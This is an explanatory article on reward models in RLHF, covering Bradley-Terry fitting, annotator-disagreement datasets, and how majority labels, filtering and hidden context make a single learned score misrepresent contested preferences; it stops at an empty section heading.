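# Reward-model uncertainty and human disagreement: why a learned preference model can look confident where values are contested

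## What is a reward model, and what can it be uncertain about?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Companies that build chatbots use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores answers in place of people, who could not keep up with the number written during training.

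The method suits questions for which nobody can specify a good answer in advance. It is easier to say which of two pieces of advice is better than to rate one out of ten, so developers ask people for comparisons. But people who compare the same two answers often disagree, sometimes because one of them was not paying attention and sometimes because they want different things. The reward model still returns one number per answer. How developers fit the model determines whether that number reflects any of the disagreement.

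### RLHF step by step

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their 84-year-old mother fell last month and wants to keep living alone. The user asks whether to press her to move into a care home. Response A advises respecting her wish and making the house safer. Response B advises pressing for the move. Both are well written, and neither contains a factual error.

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer first collects comparisons, in which an annotator, usually paid, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some developers ask for rankings instead. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer the better response, but most developers discard this information, as Lambert reports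 in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Meta used it to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

Next the developer trains the reward model, which is a language model with one small layer added at the end. That layer turns the network's internal summary of the prompt and response into a single number. Training adjusts the network until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

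The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Annotators take no part in this step, so if 40 out of 100 people preferred response B, their preference affects the policy only through the reward model's scores.

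### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them borrow one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is $e^r$, where $r$ is the score, the chance that a judge prefers A to B becomes

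$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin, so adding 5 to both does not change the result. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and a response that scores 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another.

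To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each recorded choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is small when the chosen response has the higher score and grows quickly when it has the lower one. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. A few values show how the probability and the loss depend on the margin.

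| Margin, A minus B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Suppose 100 people compare the two care-home responses, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. If all 100 votes go into the training set, a margin of 2.2 gives a small loss on each vote for A and a large loss on each vote for B, for an average of 0.98. A margin of 0.405 gives an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. The formula therefore doesn't force a lopsided score on a split question. A network that fitted these 100 votes well would give A a 60% chance of being preferred.

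It is harder to say what the 60% stands for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss, and explicitly does not claim that human values are literally scalar. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, traces the justification for a single score to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947, which shows that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain axioms, such as transitivity. The lecture then concedes that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. Preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular on complex choices.

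Even if annotators were perfectly consistent, the theorem would give each of the hundred people a utility function of their own but none for the group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a score learned from many evaluators' pooled comparisons reflects an aggregation rule rather than a neutral "human preference". That rule depends on whom the developer sampled, how they modelled the labels and which loss they chose.

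### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

Suppose a trained reward model puts the margin between the care-home responses at 0.405, which means a 60% chance that A is preferred. At least three situations could produce that figure.

The training set may have contained very little about ageing parents. In that case, the network extrapolated from other material, and a second network trained on a slightly different sample might have given 45% or 80%. This doubt about the right score, caused by limited data, is model uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty.

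The annotators may also have been careless. If everyone who reads both responses properly prefers A, but each annotator skims four pairs in five and chooses at random on those, A gets all of the careful fifth of the votes and half of the rest, or 60% in total. Real annotation work is presumably better than this, but vague instructions, fatigue and day-to-day changes in one person's preferences also push votes toward an even split.

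In the remaining case, the annotators read carefully and disagreed. Sixty put the mother's independence first, forty put her safety first, and all of them would answer the same way next week. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of systematic disagreement over values, how to interpret the labelling guidelines, and the trade-off between being helpful and avoiding harm. It cites annotator agreement of only about 63% on a widely used Anthropic dataset.

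The careless crowd and the divided crowd produce identical data, 60 votes to 40. Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish them, because everyone in the divided crowd would repeat their answer, while people in the careless crowd would do so only about 52% of the time. A training set with one vote per person contains no second answers, however large it is.

The usual technical vocabulary blurs the distinction. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, follows the common practice of dividing uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise inherent in the data. Misclicks and moral disagreement both count as aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models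 that estimate their own uncertainty, explicitly states the underlying assumption that there is one deterministic reward function and that each label is a weighted coin toss with odds set by the margin. On that assumption, the forty people who put safety first are noise around a single true margin in favour of A.

*RewardUQ* also gives the arithmetic for how more data affects uncertainty. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the variance of the next vote is the variance in the model's estimate of A's share plus the average variance of a single vote around that share. With A's share near 60%, the total is about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After 10 votes from different people, roughly 0.024 of that total comes from uncertainty about the share, which leaves the estimate uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. After 1,000 votes, that part falls to about 0.00024, or about 1.5 points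 either way, but the total is still about 0.24. The developer now knows quite precisely that people split 60 to 40, but the next person's vote is still just as hard to predict.

Clearer instructions and a slower pace would move the careless crowd towards unanimity for A, but would leave the divided crowd as split as before. The two cases overlap somewhat, since some of the disagreement that Wang and colleagues describe concerns the guidelines themselves. Better guidelines would settle part of it, but not the question of whether an old woman's independence is worth the risk of another fall.

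Uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are calibrated. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives a response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. This definition leaves open what counts as winning. *RewardUQ* tests its models on benchmark pairs with one preferred response each, but another researcher could use the share of votes among a panel of annotators, or among the public that will use the chatbot. The choice changes what the model should predict. If people always split 60 to 40 on a set of pairs, and a reward model always favours the majority's side, it must predict close to 100% to be calibrated to the recorded majority winners, but 60% to be calibrated to people's votes. Any claim that a reward model is calibrated should therefore say what it is calibrated to.

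### What developers train on in 2026

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists two sources of reward now used besides learned preference scores: rule-based checks, which compare a final answer with a known solution, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assess a response. Developers often give the judge a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and the results are combined into a single reward.

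Developers have largely switched to automatic checks for mathematics and programming, because a program can confirm the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) states that no program can verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks. Advice about a parent's care is one such task, and developers have taken different approaches to it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved furthest from the classic approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that its developers dropped scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to check, they wrote rubrics and used a generative reward model, which reasons in text before giving a judgement. The same network writes and judges the answers, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. The company says that this requires only a minimal set of human annotations. Lambert's textbook, however, reports that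 generative reward models tend to score lower than conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks.

Other developers mix methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes automatic verifiers for checkable tasks, a rubric-based judge for research reports and, for other tasks, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. The developers trained the generative reward model on preference pairs with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry one, so the newer design still makes the old statistical assumption. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, generative reward models and "outcome reward models". Lambert notes that people use this last term in several senses, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether human comparisons shaped the scores.

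The classic recipe is also still in use. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, ends with an RLHF stage on 75,815 prompts, in which an existing Bradley-Terry reward model from the open Skywork series supplies the rewards. According to *RewardUQ*, the makers of that series trained it on around 26 million preference pairs. *Rufus-Air* therefore relies on a very large set of other people's comparisons through the scores of a single network, and it describes those scores as unbounded and noisy. Wang and colleagues (September 2026) say that alignment outside checkable domains still depends on learned reward models, including generative ones.

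Changing the source of reward does not remove the care-home problem. Someone has to decide whether the rubric gives points for respecting the mother's wishes or for keeping her safe, and a judge that weighs both still returns a single verdict, as Wang and colleagues point out. Developers publish little about how they make such decisions. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its reward model without giving the number of human annotations, identifying the annotators or printing any of the rubrics. Technical reports on a handful of open models also cannot support an estimate of how much of the industry's training still relies on learned preference scores, because they do not show what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta do.

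## How often do annotators disagree, and why?

Most public preference datasets don't record disagreement, because either one annotator judged each pair of responses or the publisher merged several annotators' votes into a single label. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with the creators of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to release the individual votes. Most of the prompts in both datasets come from real conversations with chatbots.

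MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and recorded either a tie or which response was better, and whether it was significantly or slightly better. The 189 annotators came through Prolific, an online recruitment service for studies. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people from a pool of roughly 1,000 in the United States. These annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues turned the scores into preferences by treating a one-point gap between the two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

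The researchers call a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of those preferences were slight. One significant vote for A and one slight vote for B are enough, for example. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. A stricter count includes only pairs where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. In the samples that the researchers set aside for testing, 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%) met that standard.

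The scoring method may explain part of the gap between the datasets. An annotator who gives both responses a 4 counts as undecided in HelpSteer2, but might have chosen one if the task had required a direct comparison.

A pair can also diverge when most people would choose the same response. If nine people in ten would choose A, a random group of four will include at least one vote for B about 34% of the time. Ignoring ties and the strength of each vote, a dataset made up only of such pairs would have a divergence rate close to MultiPref's.

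Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Diverging Preferences* uses a weighted version for ordered scales. MultiPref's scale has five positions, from "A significantly better" through a tie to "B significantly better", and the measure squares the distance between two annotators' positions. Two opposite significant votes therefore count sixteen times as heavily as two votes one step apart. The formula is

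$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared distance between two annotators' labels for the same pair, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is what that average would be if one annotator's labels were shuffled among the pairs. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Annotators disagreed about 73% as much as expected by chance in MultiPref (kappa 0.268) and 61% as much in HelpSteer2 (kappa 0.389). Even careful annotators can produce kappas this low, because their choices look close to random when two responses are about equally good.

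### What the disagreements are about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What annotators disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | How much detail to give |
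| Format | 20% | 32% | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Which reading of the prompt to answer |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Style, mainly in creative writing |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | How much expertise to assume |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Whether a response was wrong, or how much that mattered |
| Refusal against refusal | 20% | 0% | How to decline or push back |
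| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether a safety concern justified refusing |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% | Whether to answer at all |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether the model was right to say it could not do the task |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Unclear requests cause a different kind of disagreement. When a user tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response describes the server's virtues and the other prints a command prompt.

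Disputes about refusals come closest to disputes about values, and the two datasets differ most on them. MultiPref has safety disputes and HelpSteer2 has none, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other offers some methods, so a vote between them reflects a view about how animals should be treated. But many of the other disputes are only about how to refuse. When a user asked why Latinos are privileged, both responses challenged the premise, and annotators disagreed about which did it better.

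Most of the disagreement in these datasets therefore comes from differences in taste or unclear requests, so it is weak evidence about contested values. If a reward model confidently scores pairs that annotators disagree on, its confidence is mainly about length, layout and how to interpret the request.

None of the ten categories fits the care-home dispute, in which both responses answer the question clearly but rest on different values. Such disputes may have no category because they are rare in everyday requests, or because language models wrote the responses and seldom produced one for each side.

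### Datasets built to capture differences in values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, found evidence that models seldom offer both sides. The researchers gave 21 language models everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and classified the answers on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

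Annotators usually see at most four responses to a prompt. When models wrote four responses independently, an average of only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and only 30% included a survival response. An annotator who would have preferred a religious answer to a question about grief often has none to choose, so that preference never enters the data. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the responses, and it was right on 80% to 91% of responses with known labels, but the shortage is too large for its errors to explain.

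The same study surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 prompts, participants chose among four responses: one from each end of a value scale, a balanced one and a language model's default answer. In every country, people's average choices covered all four combinations of values on the two scales, but the scales explained little of the difference between countries. At least on these prompts, nationality predicts people's preferences much less well than national stereotypes suggest. Nearly all of the models' English answers combined secular and self-expression values, but only 41% of participants' scores did.

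Some of the spread among participants must be due to chance. Each person's position on a scale is an average of about seven choices, if the two scales had equal numbers of prompts. If people chose at random among the three value-coded responses, their positions would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some would land in every corner. The survey is good evidence of lasting differences in values only to the extent that participants' positions vary more than this.

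To get more varied responses, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write all four at once and make them represent diverse values. Traditional responses then appeared in 60% of sets and survival responses in 53%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question.

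In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to raise contested topics themselves. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about their own values and two about something that people in their community would disagree on. Abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and gender identity came up often. Participants rated up to four opening responses on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

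Before the conversations, participants also rated what they wanted from a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. They broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings between 86 and 89. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from samples of 100 people are noisy, so some of these regional differences may not hold up in a larger study. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance with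 four options. No model suited everyone, but this doesn't show that people's values conflict, because several equally good answers could also keep any one model below half.

Another limitation of using PRISM to measure disagreement is that each participant wrote their own prompts, so two people's ratings may differ because they asked different things. The researchers partly addressed this by finding near-identical prompts, including one group in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when the question was the same, but fourteen people are too few to measure how much of that difference comes from religion.

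*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer conversations and far more raters. In the main part, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In a second part, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The raters judged whether a conversation was safe and did not choose between responses, so DICES shows disagreement about safety but cannot be used directly to train a Bradley-Terry model.

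In the smaller set, 33% of individual ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe", with the rest unsure. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a chance-corrected measure, but white raters did so by two measures based on how votes clustered. The largest gap was between the crowd and Google's safety experts, whose verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert judged 30% of all conversations unsafe when the crowd judged them safe, and the reverse was true of 4%. These experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied the same values as the crowd with a better knowledge of the rules, or they may have been more cautious than the public.

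### Is the disagreement mostly noise?

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (the last word is German for "an end in itself"), Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue against treating disagreement as mostly error. If it is mostly error, a developer who merges votes into a majority label loses little and may even improve the data. They distinguish annotation errors from legitimate variation in how people judge and, citing *Diverging Preferences*, put pure annotation error at under 25% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

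The evidence does not support a limit that firm. The "errors" category, at 14% and 24%, counts pairs in which a response contained a mistake. In one example, the user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One response suggests Pollard's rho algorithm and the other suggests the sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither finds a generator. Some annotators may have erred by missing a mistake, while others may have noticed it and decided that it mattered less than the rest of the answer.

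Careless votes could also be hidden in the other nine categories, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred causes by reading the responses. They had no category for inattentive annotators, and a careless vote for a long answer looks just like a preference for long answers.

The coding was also somewhat uncertain. Three authors independently labelled another 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, and their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is only moderate, even though the coders had designed the categories themselves. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, the estimate for a cause that accounts for 20% of disagreements has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 percentage points. Style is so much more common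 a cause than outright refusal to answer that these uncertainties can't explain the gap, but they may explain the difference in error rates between the two datasets.

A little carelessness would produce a lot of apparent disagreement. If everyone who read properly preferred A, but one vote in ten was a slip, four annotators would disagree on 34% of pairs, the same share as if one person in ten sincerely preferred B. Slips at that rate are plausible. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, or 15%, for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

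But carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. Disagreement remained high after Aroyo and colleagues removed those raters, though they say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error. In Community Alignment, annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, and auditors checked the explanations. One annotator preferred a response for its measured advice and for saying that children develop at their own pace. People who can give such reasons have read the responses, even if they might choose differently another day.

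Showing annotators the same pair again later would directly test whether their disagreements are stable, but *Diverging Preferences* does not do this. Community Alignment allows a weaker test because its median annotator made 67 comparisons. A researcher could check whether people who choose traditional answers on half of their prompts also choose them on the other half. If they do, their disagreement with other annotators reflects a stable difference.

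## How does training a single reward model lose the disagreement?

Suppose five annotators compare the two care-home responses. Three prefer A, which respects the mother's wish, and two prefer B. If the developer keeps all five votes, the best-fitting margin is again 0.405, which means a 60% chance that A is preferred. The developer can lose that 60% when collecting, merging or filtering the votes, or when fitting the scores.

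### From five votes to one label

The cheapest design pays one annotator per pair. The dataset contains a single vote, which goes to A with probability 60% and to B with probability 40%, and nothing in the dataset marks the pair as contested. The loss on a single vote has no minimum, because every increase in the recorded winner's margin lowers it further. A network that fit the pair in isolation would keep raising the margin until training stopped.

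Reward models generalise across pairs. If the dataset contains thousands of similar dilemmas, each judged by one person, and people split about 60/40 on them, a model that can't tell the dilemmas apart will learn to predict the majority choice with a probability near 60%. So a dataset with one vote per pair contains almost no information about disagreement on a particular question, but it can still show how much people disagree on that type of question.

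A developer who pays for five votes on a comparison often merges them into a majority label. A three-to-two vote for A then gets the same label, "A wins", as a unanimous one.

| What the developer keeps | Target for the chance that A wins | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| All five votes, or the soft label of 3/5 | 60% | 0.405 |
| One vote, from someone who prefers A | 100% | As large as possible |
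| One vote, from someone who prefers B | 0% | As large as possible, in favour of B |
| The majority label from a 3–2 split | 100% | As large as possible |
| The majority label from a 5–0 vote | 100% | As large as possible |

In practice margins stay finite, because training stops at some point and similar pairs carry conflicting labels. Majority labels still inflate them. If 60% of the population would choose A, a random panel of five has a majority for A about 68% of the time. A network that averages over many such panels learns a margin of 0.77, nearly double the 0.405 that matches the population's split. If 80% would choose A, a panel has a majority for A 94% of the time, and the margin again roughly doubles, from 1.39 to 2.79.

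That is an improvement if the minority votes are slips, but a mistake if the two people who chose B meant it.

### Filtering out the contested pairs

Some developers also remove pairs on which annotators disagree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia did this for a second set of labels on the HelpSteer2 responses. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted to discourage neutral ratings.

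For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar votes and rounded to the nearest whole number, which they describe as in line with the original HelpSteer2 release. They left about three pairs in ten out of the reward model's training data, 10% because the three votes spanned more than two points and another 22% because the average rounded to zero.

Suppose the three annotators who prefer A give it strengths of 2, 2 and 1, and the other two prefer B at strengths of 2 and 3. The three most similar votes are the ones for A. They average 1.67, so the dataset records "A is better" at strength 2, and the votes for B are discarded as outliers. Nearly every 3–2 split ends this way, because three votes for the same response are at most two points apart on this scale, while any three votes that include both sides are at least two points apart. A dissenting vote can be among the chosen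 three only when there is a tie.

If a pair has only three annotators, a 2–1 split always excludes it, because either the votes span more than two points or they are all slight preferences that average out near zero. Under these rules, for every pair left in the training set, the votes used for its label all favour the same response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that their quadratic-weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.878 after filtering, and take this as a sign of reliable data. But most of that rise is an artifact of the procedure, which removes the dissenting votes before measuring agreement.

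The researchers filtered the data because they wanted pairs for which annotators could confidently establish a ground truth. They cite evidence that reward models trained on noisier datasets did little better than chance on the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Their best model scored 94.1% on the whole benchmark, the top result among more than 140 models in October 2024. However, RewardBench counts a model as correct whenever it scores the designated response higher, so a model gets no credit for recognising that preferences are nearly evenly split.

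### What happens to the strength of a preference

The HelpSteer2-Preference labels record how strongly annotators preferred a response, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction. Suppose three people thought A was slightly better (1 point) and two thought B was much better (3 points). The average of all five votes favours B by 0.6 points. But the label is based on only the three most similar votes, which are all for A, so it becomes "A is slightly better", and the loss then ignores "slightly".

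Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also tested two losses that use strength. One subtracts the strength from the margin before applying the logistic function, so the loss stays high until the margin exceeds the strength. The other multiplies the loss by the strength, which is equivalent to repeating the pair two or three times in the dataset. Reward models trained from the same language model scored 91.5% on RewardBench with both the ordinary loss and the subtracting version, and 92.7% with the multiplying version.

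Neither loss recovers the two votes for B, because the strength applies to the merged label. The average of five strengths also isn't obviously a better guide than the vote count, because one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and the data doesn't put them on a common scale.

### What a single score cannot represent

If the developer keeps every vote and trains on soft labels, the reward model can match any split exactly when there are only two responses. With three responses, it may not be able to, because there are three pairs but only two independent margins. The margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, a model that matches those splits must predict that 69% prefer A to C, even if people's votes on that pair split differently.

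People with different priorities can easily break this rule. Suppose response C suggests a trial stay in the care home. One third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting model gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair. Opinion is less evenly divided than that, so using a single score for each response doesn't always make the model overconfident.

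Even with only two responses, soft labels also can't capture how strongly people hold their preferences. A hundred people who don't care which care-home response they get will split about 50–50 if the task forces them to choose. Another hundred, of whom fifty would be angry to receive A and fifty would be angry to receive B, will also split 50–50. The correct Bradley-Terry margin is zero for both groups, and a reward model that outputs it is perfectly calibrated to people's votes. But the developer can use either response for the indifferent group, while either response would fail half of the polarised group.

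Annotators could help distinguish indifference from disagreement by reporting ties, saying how strongly they feel or answering again later, but the ordinary loss doesn't use this information. Forcing a choice can still reveal small differences that ratings miss. When both responses in a pair had the same helpfulness rating, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. However, forcing a choice also makes real indifference look like disagreement.

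### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) puts these losses into a general theory. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model, most obviously the annotator's identity, but also the criterion they were applying, a lapse of attention, or even the day of the week.

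In their model, a person's utility for a response depends on the response, $a$, and on the hidden context, $z$. Each person picks the response with the higher utility and counts as half a vote for each if the two are equal. The reward model never receives $z$, so the only thing it can learn about a pair is the share of contexts in which one response wins:

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

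This formula gives 50% for the indifferent hundred and for the polarised hundred.

A context is hidden only if the network can't infer it from the text. This was a problem when the researchers used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two parts had such different prompts that a reward model could infer which criterion applied. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion.

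Researchers then tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each test pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, and a model trained only on helpfulness labels did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both sets, without being told which criterion each label used, did so in 25.1%. That rate resulted from pooling two sets of judgements in one score, and nobody had decided it was acceptable. Since GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels, the experiment shows what hiding a criterion can do but does not measure how often human annotators' criteria conflict.

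### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main theorem is that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context pools preferences by ranking responses on their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to the other responses. If response A wins 60% of votes against B and 80% against C, its Borda count is 70%.

The proof rests on a property of logistic regression. At the lowest loss, the scores satisfy one equation for every response $a$:

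$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side adds up the wins the model predicts for $a$ against each alternative, and the right side adds up the wins it actually gets. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. A response's Borda count is its actual wins averaged over the alternatives.

The theorem assumes an unlimited number of votes, every pair of responses sampled equally often, and a score function that can take any value on any response. It still holds if training adds a penalty on large scores. It concerns only the order of the scores, not the size of the margins between them.

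Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this result by fitting a model to simulated preferences over options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their number. Half the population valued options above 0.8 at twice their number, and the other half valued them at zero. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility. In this setup, a divisive option with an average utility of 0.9 has the same Borda count as an uncontroversial option with an average utility of 0.4.

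Real datasets don't sample all pairs equally. If some responses come up more often than others, wins against them count for more. The link to Borda may break when the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other, as when developers match one strong model's answer against another's. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say they see no obvious way to extend the link to such cases.

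*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews machine learning systems that combine many people's preferences. An and Du observe that preference training amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count, even when its designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

### When the ranking matches average utility

One natural standard for a reward model is that it should rank responses by their average utility across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions about data, a reward model will meet this standard if hidden context acts like evenly spread noise. This means that the deviations of people's utilities from each response's average must have the same distribution for every response and be independent across responses. The deviations must also meet a mild technical condition, which normally distributed noise satisfies.

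Carelessness nearly meets this condition, because a distracted annotator misjudges every response in much the same way. Disagreement over values often fails to meet it, because people's utilities vary more for a response that takes a side than for one that hedges, and people who like the advice to respect the mother's wish tend to dislike the advice to overrule it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the ranking can still be correct when it isn't met.

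It can also come out wrong in a surprising way. One might expect trouble only where the majority prefers the response with the lower average utility. The researchers give a counterexample with three responses, here called P, Q and R:

| Response | Who values it at what | Average utility | Share of votes won against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
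| Q | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| R | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

The 10% who value Q at 1 all value P at 0. P beats both Q and R by 60 to 40, and Q beats R by 90 to 10, so in every pair a majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. But Q's large margin over R gives it a higher Borda count than P. Solving the equations above for this case shows that the fitted model gives P a 46% chance of beating Q, although 60% of people prefer P. If the comparisons had not included R, the model would have predicted 60%.

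Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two responses, A and B, and two imaginary populations. Everyone in both populations values A at 0. In the first, half value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average by 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average by 1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so an algorithm that receives only votes must return the same answer for both and will be wrong about one.

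Some methods that train several reward functions record who cast each vote. Doing so here would show that there are two camps, but not how much each camp cares, which is how the two populations differ.

### The financial-aid example

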